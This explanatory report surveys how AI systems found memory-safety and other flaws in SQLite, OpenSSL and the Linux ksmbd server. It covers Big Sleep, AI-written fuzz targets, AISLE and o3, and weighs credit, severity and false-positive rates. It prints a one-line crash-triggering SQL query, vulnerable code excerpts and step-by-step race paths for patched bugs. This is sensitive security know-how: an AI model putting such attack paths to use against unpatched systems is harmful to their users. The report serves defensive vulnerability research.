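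The array is on the stack, the area of memory where a function keeps its working variables. In Google's tests, the stray write replaced half of one of these variables, `pConstraint`, which holds the address of the condition that the function is examining. The function then used the damaged address to look for the next condition. Google Project Zero called this likely exploitable, although exploitability depends on how the compiler arranges the variables. An attacker could not freely choose the value written, because it is the position of the `ROWID` condition in the list. Google did not publish an exploit.

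One line of SQL is enough to trigger the bug:

```sql
SELECT * FROM generate_series(1,10,1) WHERE ROWID = 1;
```

The bug was probably about seven weeks old when Google reported it. According to a note in Debian's later version of the source file, *series.c*, SQLite's developers extended this function on 22 August 2024 so that it could use conditions on the `value` column. An older version of the function did not have the bug. Google tested a development version from 5 October and, according to SC Media, reported the problem on 9 October. SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before the bug reached any official release. The repaired function treats `ROWID` as another name for `value`.

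### How the agent found it

Google Project Zero published extracts from the successful run. The agent started from a commit that made a fairly large change to how SQLite plans queries on virtual tables when the queries' conditions contain "OR". It guessed that the planner might now mishandle some conditions, and named two functions to check.

After reading more of the code, the agent tried to check its guess by running a modified test from the commit. The test failed because it needed an extension for the Tcl programming language, which Google's build of SQLite lacked. The agent worked this out from the error message. It still needed a virtual table, so it searched the source code for built-in ones, found several, and picked `generate_series` as a starting point.

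The agent's theory was still vague at this stage. It set out to write a query that "might trigger incorrect constraint handling", without saying what the mistake would be. The query reached the planning function the agent had wanted to test, which called `seriesBestIndex`, and the assertion failed. The agent had found a different bug from the one it was looking for, and this bug was only loosely connected to the starting commit. Google's team said that this often happens to human researchers as well.

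After the program crashed, the agent became much more precise. It traced the failed assertion to the column number, listed the numbers of the four columns, and found that a condition on `ROWID` would produce -1. It then wrote the one-line query above, predicted that it would cause a crash, and confirmed this in the debugger. The team considered its final summary almost ready to send to the developers. Along the way, the agent made the small mistake of stating that any column number below 1 would trigger the bug, but the `value` column has the number 0 and is safe.

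Luck played a part, since the agent turned to `generate_series` only after the Tcl test failed. But it also had to understand why the test had failed and write a working replacement. In other runs the model used `generate_series` immediately, which suggests that it had learned about SQLite during training. Google's team remarked that the agent seemed to know a lot more about SQLite than they did. Such knowledge is probably less useful in a CTF puzzle, which usually involves a small program written for the puzzle. This may be one reason why a model with a low puzzle score could find a bug in a famous program.

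Google Project Zero did not publish how many commits it tried, how many runs failed or how much the experiment cost. The discovery shows that Gemini 1.5 Pro could find a bug like this once, but not how often it would succeed. Comparing the discovery with the Cybench result also isn't a controlled comparison, because some of the difference may come from the tools and retries that had already raised the model's CyberSecEval 2 scores.

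### Why fuzzing had missed it

SQLite had been fuzzed extensively, but none of the usual set-ups tested the faulty code, so fuzzing missed a bug that one short query can trigger. OSS-Fuzz built SQLite without the `generate_series` extension, and a second harness, `fuzzingshell.c`, contained an older version of the function. SQLite's developers also had a configuration for running the fuzzer AFL on the same program that the agent used, but few people seemed to use it.

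Google's team ran AFL on that program to find out whether the bug would have been easy to catch with the right set-up. They first checked that the starting inputs contained `generate_series` and `rowid`. After 150 CPU-hours, AFL had not found the bug. The team then made the task easier, for example by adding the necessary keywords to AFL's dictionary of SQL terms. They concluded that AFL would find the bug quickly only if one of its starting inputs was already very close to the query that causes the crash.

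Coverage helps the fuzzer little here, unlike in LLVM's "HI!" example, because a harmless condition on `start` runs the same faulty lines as a condition on `ROWID`. Coverage therefore does not steer the fuzzer towards inputs that combine the two keywords. Google Project Zero (2026) describes the same problem in libxslt, a library that transforms XML documents. A recent bug there appears only when a query passes the result of one particular function to another, and a fuzzer can cover both functions without combining them.

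The experiment is still weak evidence that the bug was hard for fuzzers in general. 150 CPU-hours is about six days on one processor core, much less than a continuously running service would use. AFL is also poorly suited to SQL, as Google's team acknowledged. It changes its inputs more or less blindly, so most of the results are not valid SQL and SQLite rejects them.

The team thought, but did not test, that a fuzzer built specifically for SQLite would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep at finding vulnerabilities. Such a fuzzer would follow the grammar of SQL, so most of its queries would run, and it could be set to combine unusual features. Someone would have to build it and include the right extension, whereas Big Sleep found the extension by reading the source code. *FuzzySQL* (2026) describes a database fuzzer that combines the two approaches. It generates queries from a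 grammar, reverses their conditions to reach different parts of the code, and uses a language model to repair some of the queries that fail.

### How serious the bug was

Google Project Zero believed this to be the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory-safety bug in widely used software. The bug never reached SQLite's users. Google's team saw that as an advantage, because attackers have no chance to use a flaw that developers fix before release. That is a good argument for running such agents on new code. But because this bug was caught before release, it is little evidence of whether Big Sleep could find older bugs that had survived years of testing.

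Even in a release, the bug would have affected few people. SQLite enables `generate_series` by default only in its command-line shell, a program for typing queries by hand, and not in the library that other applications include. Glazunov told SQLite's developers that this limited the bug's impact. An attacker would also need a way to run their own query. SQLite's developers say that every vulnerability reported in SQLite so far has required an attacker either to run arbitrary SQL or to get an application to open a malicious database file, and that few applications allow either.

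The human contribution is harder to assess. Google's team chose where the search began, but the commit that led the agent to the bug did not point to the faulty function. The agent found that function by itself. The original bug report credits Glazunov and does not mention AI, so someone who read only that report would not have known about the agent's role.

### The July 2025 case

Big Sleep's next widely reported SQLite find was in released software. On 15 July 2025, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced in *A summer of security* (Walker, 2025) that the agent had discovered CVE-2025-6965, a flaw known only to attackers, who were likely to use it soon. He believed this was the first time anyone had used an AI agent to directly foil an attempt to exploit a vulnerability.

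This time the agent started from limited clues rather than a commit. A Google spokesperson explained in The Record's *Google says 'Big Sleep' AI tool found bug hackers planned to use* that the company's threat analysts had found traces of attackers preparing a zero-day but could not tell which flaw it was. The analysts passed the clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to identify the flaw. Google would not say who the attackers were or what the clues contained. The agent had a fairly small search to do if the clues pointed to a particular part of SQLite, but a much harder task than in 2024 if they showed only that SQLite was the target.

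The flaw affected aggregate queries, which calculate totals, averages and similar figures. SQLite numbers the columns that such a query refers to, but it stored each number in a 16-bit space that could hold nothing higher than 32,767, so 32,768 became -32,768. According to Google's technical report, which Coopersmith (2025) quotes in *SQLite*, the program then used this negative number as a position in an array, reading and then writing memory outside the array. As in the 2024 bug, a debug build stopped at an assertion, while a release build continued and corrupted its memory.

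Accounts differ on how serious the flaw was and when it was fixed. Google's report rates it as high severity and warns that it could let an attacker run code remotely. SQLite's developers mention only a read past the end of an array, and say that the attacker must first be able to insert SQL into an application. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a score of 7.2 under one version of the CVSS scale and 9.8 under another. SQLite's developers say they fixed the flaw on 27 June and released the fix on 28 June, but Google says in its report that it reported the flaw on 28 June and that the flaw was fixed on 30 June.

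The flaw affected far more software than the 2024 bug. The official catalogue entry, MITRE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), lists every SQLite version before 3.50.2 as vulnerable. In October 2026 it also listed products from the engineering company Siemens. The entry credits Vlad Stolyarov of Google's Threat Analysis Group, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep". Walker's announcement had named only Big Sleep as the discoverer.

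Nobody outside Google has been able to confirm that an attack was coming. SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* noted that the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities contained no SQLite flaws, though the catalogue is incomplete. In April 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded a proof of concept for CVE-2025-6965 but no attacks. One would expect no recorded attacks whether Google had stopped the attack in time or the attackers had never been close to launching one.

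## OpenSSL bugs found by AI-written fuzz tests and by AI code analysis

Big Sleep read SQLite's code and wrote the query that crashed it. The Google team that runs OSS-Fuzz used its model only to write fuzz targets for an ordinary fuzzer. In September 2024, this method found CVE-2024-9143 in OpenSSL. Less than a year later, the security company AISLE began reporting OpenSSL flaws that it said an AI system had found by analysing the code.

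### How the model writes a fuzz target

In 2023, OSS-Fuzz reached only about 30% of an average project's code. More fuzz targets would help, but maintainers, many of them volunteers, had to write them. Google (2023) tried having a language model write them instead. On tinyxml2, a small library that reads XML files, the model's targets raised line coverage from 38% to 69%. Google estimated that doing the same by hand would have taken at least a day, and that doing it for every project in OSS-Fuzz would have taken several years.

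A developer who fuzzes a piece of code goes through five steps. By November 2024 the model could do the first four, according to Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024):

1. **Draft the target.** The model writes a first version for one chosen function.
2. **Fix compile errors.** If the draft does not compile, the model gets the error messages and tries again. One draft used a data type, `MultiPartFile`, that did not exist in the library it was testing.
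3. **Run it briefly and correct mistakes.** A target that crashes at once is probably faulty itself. One target for SQLite tried to open a stored value in a table that did not exist, and the model repaired it by creating the table first.
4. **Run it for longer and sort the crashes.** The model reads each crash report and decides whether the fault lies in the project or in the target. In one crash in the compression library Snappy, AddressSanitizer had detected a real use-after-free, but the model worked out that the fuzz target had released the memory too early. Snappy was not at fault.
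5. **Fix the vulnerability.** Google was working on this step but had no results to share.

People still reviewed the crashes, because the team was not yet confident enough in the model's sorting to do without them.

Much of the improvement since 2023 came from better prompts. The first prompts contained little beyond fixed examples and compiler errors, and a model that lacks information about a project tends to generate false details. So Google indexed the projects in OSS-Fuzz to let its software add relevant facts to prompts automatically. A prompt could then include the signature of the function being tested (its name, inputs and output), its source code, the code that calls it, the definitions of the data types it uses and the project's existing tests.

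It is not certain which model was used. SC Media reports that code-bison, an older code-writing model from Google, was used in all 26 cases that Google announced. The project's own description, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *oss-fuzz-gen*, gives the model only as "Vertex AI", the name of Google's cloud AI platform. In the project's list of supported models, that name appears only beside two versions of code-bison, so SC Media is probably right. If so, the model was older than any of the eight that Zhang and colleagues tested on Cybench.

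### What the new targets reached

In January 2024, the AI-written targets reached new code in 160 projects, but for many others the model could not produce a working target. By November, the targets had reached new code in 272 C and C++ projects, with more than 370,000 newly covered lines in total.

In Google's most striking example, coverage of oneDNN, a library for neural-network calculations, rose from 77 lines to 5,434. This gain is less impressive than it looks because the human-written targets had compiled only 210 lines of the library. According to the project's description, new targets can bring in extra code and so produce very high percentages. The file-synchronisation tool casync is a fairer example. Its existing targets covered 124 of 1,678 lines, and the new ones added 1,120.

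The new targets exposed 26 vulnerabilities in projects that fuzzers had already tested for hundreds of thousands of hours. That is roughly one for every 14,000 newly covered lines, and Google thought its results probably contained more. The project's list later grew to 30 bugs, including 19 out-of-bounds reads. The OpenSSL flaw is the only one listed with a CVE number. The model worked from the project's default prompt for 27 of the 30 bugs, and only one came from an agent.

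### How a tested line can still hide a flaw

The AI-written target that exposed the cJSON bug tested a function that already had a human-written target. An invented function shows how a second target can find what the first one missed:

```c
int count_digits(const char *text, size_t len) {
    size_t i = 0;
    while (text[i] >= '0' && text[i] <= '9')  /* never checks len */
        i++;
    return (int)i;
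}
```

Suppose one fuzz target adds a zero byte to the end of every input, as C programs usually do with text. The loop always stops at or before that byte, so this target could run for years and cover every line without crashing. A second target passes the same bytes and their length, but doesn't add the zero. As soon as the fuzzer tries an input of only digits, the loop reads past the end and AddressSanitizer stops the program.

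The cJSON bug was also an out-of-bounds read. Google adds that the same code can behave differently under different flags and configurations, which coverage does not measure. This is a good reason to write several fuzz targets for one function. Few volunteers would spend a day on a second target for code that the first already covers, but a model can easily write another.

### The OpenSSL flaw

CVE-2024-9143 is in OpenSSL's code for a rarely used family of elliptic curves, those over binary fields, written GF(2^m). Each number in such a field is a string of m bits, which the code treats as a polynomial with coefficients of 0 or 1. If the product of two numbers is too long, the code divides it by a fixed "field polynomial" and keeps the remainder. For four-bit numbers, the field polynomial could be x⁴ + x + 1. The constant term must be 1, because otherwise the polynomial would be divisible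 by x and the arithmetic would no longer form a field.

OpenSSL stores a field polynomial as a list of exponents, so x⁴ + x + 1 becomes 4, 1, 0. The division loop reads this list until it reaches the 0. If a program supplies x⁴ + x instead, the list has no 0, so the loop continues past the end. It then treats the memory there as further exponents and uses them to calculate where to read and write.

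OpenSSL (2024) could not easily rule out that an attacker could run code this way, but few programs, if any, were exposed. Most protocols allow only curves from a named list. Those that accept custom curves use an encoding called X9.62, which cannot represent a field polynomial without a constant term. Website certificates use the same encoding. An attacker would need a program that accepted curves from untrusted sources in some "exotic" format and passed them directly to OpenSSL's low-level functions. OpenSSL knew of no protocol that worked this way. It rated the flaw Low on its own scale, despite the medium CVSS score, and included the fix in the next regular release instead of issuing a special one.

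The encoding that protected users probably also helped keep testers from finding the bug for two decades. A fuzzer could generate malformed certificates for years without producing a field polynomial that lacked its constant term. To trigger the bug, a fuzz target had to call the low-level functions directly with a polynomial generated by the fuzzer.

### Who found it

OpenSSL credits the discovery to "Google OSS-Fuzz-Gen", the software that connects the model to the fuzzers. The model wrote the test, the fuzzer generated the invalid polynomial, and Viktor Dukhovni, an OpenSSL developer, wrote the fix. A developer who knew that a field polynomial must have a constant term might have written a test that produced only valid polynomials, and so missed the bug.

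The model's contribution still mattered because it had to learn an unfamiliar interface from the source code and use it correctly enough for crashes to point to real bugs. Its predecessor in 2023 often failed to do this at the first attempt. The task takes ordinary programming skill, which capture-the-flag puzzles hardly test, so a low puzzle score was a poor guide to whether a model could help find bugs this way.

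Google had an earlier sign that the method would work. In 2023, a fuzz target written by an AI model rediscovered CVE-2022-3602, a known, serious OpenSSL flaw, in code that no fuzz target had previously reached.

### AISLE's search of the same library

AISLE sells an AI system that finds and repairs vulnerabilities, so OpenSSL's records are a better source on its successes than its own count, which is also advertising. OpenSSL (2025) listed three flaws in its advisory of 30 September 2025, all reported by Stanislav Fort of AISLE. AISLE describes this as three of four, apparently because it includes an earlier flaw in a command-line tool, which is listed in OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.5*. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits AISLE's researchers for all twelve flaws published on 27 January 2026. On 7 April, OpenSSL (2026) credited them for five of seven flaws.

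| OpenSSL advisory | Flaws | Crediting AISLE | Severity of AISLE's flaws | Also credited to others | Fixes AISLE wrote or co-wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 3 | 3 | 2 Moderate, 1 Low | 0 | 3 |
| January 2026 | 12 | 12 | 1 High, 1 Moderate, 10 Low | 1 | 5 |
| April 2026 | 7 | 5 | 5 Low | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 22 | 20 | 1 High, 3 Moderate, 16 Low | 4 | 10 |

The High-severity flaw, CVE-2025-15467, is a missing size check in how OpenSSL handles encrypted messages in CMS, a format used by secure email. These messages can carry an initialisation vector, a short value that the cipher needs before it can start. OpenSSL copied this value into a fixed-size space on the stack, so an attacker could send an oversized value and overwrite the memory beyond it. The attacker needed no key, because the copying happened before OpenSSL checked whether the message was genuine. The OpenSSL project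 warned that the flaw might let an attacker run code, depending on the machine's defences. The flaw affected version 3.0 and later but not the older 1.1.1, so it was not decades old.

Most of the others would be hard to use in an attack. CVE-2026-22795, for example, can only crash a program, and only if someone opens a malicious PKCS#12 file. People normally use these files to store their own private keys, so they have little reason to open a stranger's. Severity ratings also vary by organization. Fort notes in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* that one of the April flaws was rated 9.1, or critical, in the US vulnerability database but Low by OpenSSL. On certain processors, the flaw makes OpenSSL read up to 15 bytes past the end of the data, which causes a crash only if the program's accessible memory ends at exactly the same point.

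### Flaws that do not crash

AISLE's list includes several flaws that a fuzzer with a crash detector would have had trouble finding, even with good targets. The `openssl dgst` tool, which can sign files, ignored everything after the first 16 megabytes with certain signature algorithms and reported success. Someone could alter the rest of the file without invalidating the signature. Another flaw left up to 15 bytes at the end of a message unencrypted when a program called certain low-level functions directly. In both cases the program finishes normally but produces the wrong output, so a fuzzer needs an extra check that the output is correct.

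A third flaw was in OpenSSL's code for SM2, a signature algorithm, on 64-bit ARM processors. Signing time depended slightly on the private key, so an attacker who timed many signatures might be able to work out the key. Fort measured the timing difference but did not try to recover a key over a network.

The April flaw that reads 15 bytes too many involves memory, but AddressSanitizer would probably miss it too, because compilers don't add AddressSanitizer's checks to hand-written assembly code.

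Finding these bugs required comparing what the code did with what it was supposed to do, which is a different skill from writing fuzz targets. This is much closer to how Big Sleep worked on SQLite. It is also stronger evidence that AISLE's system can reason about code, provided that the system, and not AISLE's staff, did the reasoning.

### How much AISLE's system did

AISLE is the only source for the claim that its system found the flaws autonomously. In its records, OpenSSL credits "Stanislav Fort (Aisle Research)" and his colleagues by name and does not mention AI, whereas in the 2024 advisory it credits Google's software. The records do confirm that the flaws were real, when AISLE reported them, and whose fixes OpenSSL accepted.

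Fort describes a system that combines several models to find flaws, sort reports and write fixes in a single loop. The company says people choose the targets and supervise the system but do not search for the flaws. Fort says the system produced the fixes credited to AISLE researchers, and that OpenSSL's maintainers accepted them with minor changes or none. OpenSSL's records support the total of ten fixes, though OpenSSL's own developers share the credit for two of them.

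If this description is accurate and most of the system's results were correct, the system would be at A4 on Lbath and colleagues' scale. But Fort does not name the models or give the number of runs, the cost or the share of reports that were false, which Heelan did give for o3. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether the 20 accepted flaws came from 25 reports or from 2,000, with AISLE's staff discarding the rest.

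OpenSSL and AISLE also have a fairly close relationship. OpenSSL lists AISLE as an in-kind supporter, and OpenSSL's maintainers can run AISLE's system on proposed code changes. This could make OpenSSL more generous towards the company, but there is no sign of that in the severity ratings.

### Other people found some of the same flaws

Other researchers also found some of the flaws AISLE reported, sometimes before AISLE did. The flaw rated Moderate in the January release concerned PBMAC1, a method of protecting PKCS#12 files with a password. According to OpenSSL (2026), AISLE reported it on 11 September 2025, and Hamza, a researcher at Metadust, reported it independently on 14 October. AISLE sent a follow-up report in November. The flaw became public on 27 January 2026, 138 days after the first report, compared with the usual deadline of 90 days.

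AISLE says its system discovered five of the seven flaws fixed in the April release, but it was the first to report only three. Five separate sources had already reported one of the other two, a crash in code for decrypting CMS messages, when AISLE reported it on 30 March. The earliest of those reports was 45 days older. OpenSSL received four reports of the other, a similar flaw, within six days, and AISLE's was the third. AISLE may well have found both without knowing about the earlier reports, but OpenSSL would have fixed them anyway.

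AISLE reported the flaw in the assembly code on 6 January, 63 days before Alex Gaynor of Anthropic did, and wrote the fix. Fort takes this as support for his view that the system around a model matters more than the model, since Anthropic had access to a stronger model. He admits that one case cannot prove much, but the evidence is weaker than he suggests, because the dates depend on when each team started looking and at which files. He is also only assuming that Gaynor used Mythos.

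In its next advisory, in June, OpenSSL (2026) published 18 flaws and credited Gaynor on seven of them and AISLE on two. Thai Duong of Calif.io, working with Claude and Anthropic's researchers, found the only one rated High, a use-after-free in the checking of signed messages. In August, OpenSSL (2026) listed nine flaws, none of them from AISLE. Filipe Casal of the security firm Trail of Bits found two of the nine in collaboration with OpenAI. These counts are not a controlled comparison either, but the earlier lead of 63 days on one bug clearly did not carry over to later advisories.

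The number of duplicate reports matters more for security than who reported a flaw first. OpenSSL's advisories from April to August 2026 covered 34 flaws, 13 of which were independently reported by at least two parties, compared with one of 12 in January. The yearly rediscovery rate of 5.7% in Lbath and colleagues' survey measures something different, but it looks far too low for OpenSSL in 2026. A long wait before publication is therefore riskier than that rate suggests.

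### What the searches left behind

AISLE missed other bugs in OpenSSL, including some in the code right next to the ones it found. Two weeks after the January release, Jan Lübbe of Pengutronix reported that the High-severity flaw also affected a second type of CMS message, and OpenSSL updated its advisory. In the PBMAC1 case, AISLE had found that OpenSSL did not check whether a file asked for a key that was too long. Five weeks after the fix came out, Pavol Žáčik of Red Hat reported that OpenSSL also did not check for keys that were too short, so an attacker could forge a file that asked for a one-byte key and have a 1 in 256 chance of success.

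Flaws similar to two of the September 2025 finds were discovered later. In May 2026, Bhabani Sankar Das reported another out-of-bounds read in the password-based decryption code where AISLE had found one. In September 2026, OpenSSL fixed a second timing leak in SM2, this time on all types of processor. Variant analysis would look in these places first. AISLE's system may have missed these flaws or may never have looked for them. Either way, it is impossible to tell from twenty finds what share of the flaws a search catches.

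Reviewers have spent years on the parts of OpenSSL that secure web traffic, but probably much less time on the unusual features where many of these bugs were. This also qualifies Fort's description of OpenSSL as one of the most heavily audited codebases in existence. Google maintains a separate version with fewer features, BoringSSL, and none of the three September flaws affected it (BoringSSL, 2025). Its developers had removed the password-based decryption code at the start, and the other two flaws entered OpenSSL after the projects separated. BoringSSL's *OpenSSL Advisory* (2026) reports that the April flaws did not affect it either.

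An automated tally, stack.watch's *OpenSSL OpenSSL Popular Crypto Implementation Library*, counted 68 OpenSSL vulnerabilities in 2026 by the middle of November, compared with 18 in all of 2025. On 1 December, Linuxiac's *OpenSSL 4.1.1 Released with Fixes for 16 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported fixes for 16 vulnerabilities, some of which may already be in that count. Most of OpenSSL's credits do not say whether the finder used AI, so they cannot show how much of the increase is due to it. Attackers do not seem to have used the new flaws much so far. The only OpenSSL vulnerability that stack.watch shows in CISA's catalogue of known exploited flaws is Heartbleed, from 2014.

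## The Linux file-server bug found by OpenAI's o3

In May 2025, security researcher Sean Heelan tested OpenAI's o3 on part of the Linux kernel and counted both its successes and its failures. His experiment was much smaller than AISLE's work on OpenSSL, but AISLE published its accepted flaws without its failures. From Heelan's figures, readers can estimate how often o3 succeeded and how much he had to read for each success.

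### ksmbd and the set-up

SMB is the protocol that Windows computers use to share files over a network. On Linux, the usual SMB server is Samba, an ordinary program. A newer server, ksmbd, does the same job inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. Commenters in the Hacker News discussion of Heelan's *I used o3 to find a remote zeroday* said that people choose ksmbd for speed. Memory errors are more dangerous in ksmbd than in Samba because an attacker, possibly on another computer, could use them to corrupt the kernel's memory instead of a single program's.

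SMB clients send commands such as "session setup" to log in and "logoff" to log out. ksmbd calls a matching function, or handler, for each command, as the security company Doyensec shows in *ksmbd vulnerability research* (2025). Heelan used this structure to decide which code to give the model.

He had been auditing ksmbd by hand, partly as a break from building tools for language models. When OpenAI released o3, he turned the bugs he had found into a quick benchmark. Each request was one message containing source code and instructions, and o3 replied once, without using tools.

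Heelan told o3 to look for use-after-free bugs, and briefly explained what ksmbd does and what an attacker might control. In the main instructions, published as *system_prompt_uafs.prompt*, he asked the model to write out the path from the entry point to the flaw and work out how an attacker would satisfy every condition along it. He also told it that reporting nothing was better than making a false report. He had not tested whether any of this wording helped, and compared it to "saying a prayer".

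### The known bug

The benchmark was CVE-2025-37778, a bug in how ksmbd handles logins through Kerberos, a system that many company networks use to check identities. In shortened form, with new comments, the code was:

```c
if (sess->state == SMB2_SESSION_VALID)
    ksmbd_free_user(sess->user);     /* releases the user record */

retval = ksmbd_krb5_authenticate(sess, ...);
                                     /* may fail before storing a new one */
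if (retval)
    return -EINVAL;                  /* sess->user still points to the old one */
```

An attacker first logs in, then sends another login request containing Kerberos data that ksmbd will reject. The function handling that request frees the old user record, fails to create a new one and returns an error. Its caller then reads the freed record. To find the bug, a reader must work out how to reach the line that frees the record, notice that the next call can fail without replacing it, and know that other code will still use the freed record. Heelan thought this was "not trivial", but he could have explained the whole path to a colleague in ten minutes.

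He gave o3 the session setup handler, the functions it calls down to a depth of three, and the shared code that reads packets, chooses a handler and closes connections. This came to about 3,300 lines, or 27,000 tokens. He wanted a selection rule that a program could follow, since testing o3 on hand-picked functions would be weak evidence of how an automated system would perform. But he already knew the bug, and he chose a depth of three to include all the code needed to understand it. Someone looking for an unknown bug could not choose the depth this way.

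Heelan sent the same request 100 times. He later repeated the test with more code:

| Code supplied | Model | Runs that found the Kerberos bug (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Session setup handler, about 3,300 lines | o3 | 8 |
| Session setup handler, about 3,300 lines | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 3 |
| Session setup handler, about 3,300 lines | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 |
| All command handlers, about 12,000 lines | o3 | 1 |

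In the test with 3,300 lines, o3 reported no bug in 66 runs, and Heelan counted 28 false positives. With the eight successes, these figures add up to 102, although there were only 100 runs. Heelan does not explain the difference, but some runs may have produced more than one report.

Heelan described o3's result as a two- to threefold improvement over Sonnet 3.7, but the sample is too small to be sure of that. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least as wide as eight to three would still appear about one time in five. Sonnet 3.5 might still be able to find the bug despite scoring zero, although its success rate is unlikely to be much above 3%.

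### The new bug

For the larger test, Heelan gave o3 the handlers for every command. Most of this code was in one file of about 9,000 lines, and the shared code brought the total to about 12,000 lines, or 100,000 tokens. If o3 could handle that much code, a tool could give it whole files. o3 found the Kerberos bug in only one run, down from eight in the smaller test, a drop that chance alone would rarely produce. But a report from another run described a similar bug that Heelan had not known about, now listed as CVE-2025-37899.

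This bug was in the logoff handler:

```c
ksmbd_conn_wait_idle(conn);          /* waits for this connection only */
...
if (sess->user) {
    ksmbd_free_user(sess->user);     /* releases the user record */
    sess->user = NULL;               /* then clears the pointer */
}
```

From version 3.0 of the protocol, a client can open a second connection and bind it to an existing session. Both connections then share one user record. According to o3's report, the bug could occur like this:

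1. A client logs in on connection 1 and binds connection 2 to the same session.
2. The client sends a request on connection 2, for example to write to a file. The thread handling it adds one to the session's reference count, a tally that stops the kernel from releasing an object while something is using it. This protects the session, but the user record has no such count.
3. While that thread is still working, the client logs off on connection 1. The logoff handler waits for other requests on connection 1 to finish, but not for those on connection 2. It then releases the user record.
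4. The thread on connection 2 reads the user record, for example to check whether the user is a guest. If the logoff handler has not yet cleared the pointer, the thread uses released memory, which may now hold something else. If the pointer is already clear, the thread tries to follow an empty address and the kernel can crash.

The handler waits before it frees the record, so someone reading the code with only one connection in mind would find nothing wrong. Heelan believed this was the first public discussion of a language model finding a bug of this kind.

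Both bugs had been in the kernel for years. MITRE's *CVE-2025-37778* (2025) lists the Kerberos bug as affecting kernels from Linux 5.15 (2021) onwards, and OSV's *CVE-2025-37899* (2025) traces the logoff bug to the change that introduced the Kerberos bug. Heelan's fix for the logoff bug deletes the four lines that release the record, and ksmbd's maintainer, Namjae Jeon, approved it. Kalashnikov, in *[PATCH 6.1] ksmbd*, later adapted the fix for an older series of kernels.

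### The gap in Heelan's first fix

Heelan had already proposed fixing the Kerberos bug by setting `sess->user` to NULL immediately after releasing the record. This seemed to be enough because later code checks whether the pointer is NULL before using it.

o3's report on the logoff bug showed him that it was not. The logoff handler already cleared the pointer, and it was still vulnerable, because a second connection could use the record in the short interval between the two lines. The same could happen during a Kerberos login. Heelan knew that two connections could share a session, and had even relied on this to reach an earlier ksmbd bug, but he had not thought of it when he wrote the fix. Heelan submitted a second patch to close the gap, which received its own identifier in NVD's *CVE-2025-37924 Detail*.

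Heelan then went back to o3's reports on the Kerberos bug. Some contained the same inadequate fix, while others included a warning that clearing the pointer would not help if another connection was bound to the session. He concluded that he would "in theory" have done a better job if he had used o3 to find and fix the original bug. But so many of the reports were false that he doubted he would have read each one carefully enough to notice the better advice.

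A count of the bugs o3 found would not include this benefit. The benefit also depended on Heelan recognising that a report about one function exposed a mistake in his fix for another.

### What 100 attempts buy

If each run has the same chance *p* of finding a bug and the runs are independent, the chance that all *n* runs fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

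With Heelan's two success rates for o3 on the Kerberos bug, the formula gives:

| Success rate per run | 10 runs | 28 runs | 100 runs | 230 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 57% | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 25% | 63% | 90% |

o3 would usually fail a test that allowed only one attempt at finding this bug, even with only 3,300 lines to read. OpenAI's rule for capture-the-flag tasks counts any success in 12 attempts as a pass. Under that rule, o3 would have a 63% chance of passing if it had an 8% chance of finding the bug on each run, and an 11% chance if it had a 1% chance on each run. An attacker or defender who can afford hundreds of runs has a much better chance of finding the bug.

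The 1% figure is a rough estimate, because one success in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well below 0.1% to about 5%. The estimate for the logoff bug is even less certain because Heelan learned of the bug only when o3 happened to report it. The code may have contained several bugs that o3 had a small chance of finding, and another 100 runs might have turned up a different one or none. More runs also do not help if the model has no chance of finding a particular bug.

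More runs also produce more false reports. At the rates in the smaller test, 28 runs would produce about two correct reports and eight false ones, few enough to check easily. In the larger test, Heelan estimated about 50 false reports for every true one. He does not say whether he counted the report of the Kerberos bug as true. If he did, the 100 runs produced about 100 false reports; if he did not, they produced about 50. Either way, giving the model more code made correct reports rarer and false ones more common.

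An expert who can judge a report in ten minutes would need more than eight hours to get through 50 false ones, which is reasonable for finding a serious kernel bug. The same work could take a novice weeks, and if finders submit reports without checking them, the maintainers have to do it. Kernel maintainers have said that reports rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day over two years, according to TechSpot (2026).

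Keeping only the reports that come up in several runs would save time, but it would have discarded o3's report of the logoff bug and its one report of the Kerberos bug in the larger test. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think this filter could work, though its results also show that the filter favours flaws that existing tools already detect. Models scanned the same JavaScript code five times. Of the 158 flaws reported by Claude that Snyk's own static analyser had also flagged, 134 appeared in all five runs, while 80 of the 161 that the analyser had not flagged appeared only once.

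### How much of the discovery was Heelan's

Several readers thought Heelan gave o3 too much credit. In the comments on his post, a reader named Ryan pointed out that the new bug was closely related to the one in the benchmark. Both bugs involve releasing the same user record, and Heelan had told o3 to look for exactly this kind of error. Ryan added that Heelan had really discovered the bug himself, while reading the model's output.

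The resemblance between the two bugs affects how to judge Heelan's part more than o3's. He had not shown the model the Kerberos bug or told it that one existed, so it was not working from a known example as Big Sleep had in SQLite. The new bug also requires two connections, unlike the old one. But Heelan already knew how ksmbd handled that user record, which must have helped him recognise the correct report. His success is therefore weak evidence of what someone new to the code could do with the same 100 replies. Heelan did not respond to this part of the comment.

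Retr0id, a commenter on Hacker News, similarly said that Heelan was clearly very familiar with the code and so well placed to pick out the true report. Retr0id thought the real gains would come from automating this step. Heelan agreed that a practical system would need some way to verify the model's answers. He told Ryan that with such a system, it would not matter if 99% of the answers were nonsense.

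Another commenter, moyix, said such a check already existed for memory errors, in which an agent sends requests to an unmodified ksmbd until KASAN, the kernel's version of AddressSanitizer, detects one. Later searches filter reports this way. The check should work well for the Kerberos bug, which an attacker can trigger at will. The logoff bug is harder to confirm because two requests have to overlap at the right moment. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), a study in which AI agents tried to reproduce known kernel bugs, found substantially lower success rates for bugs that depend on timing. An automatic check could therefore reject a correct report because the agent mistimed the requests.

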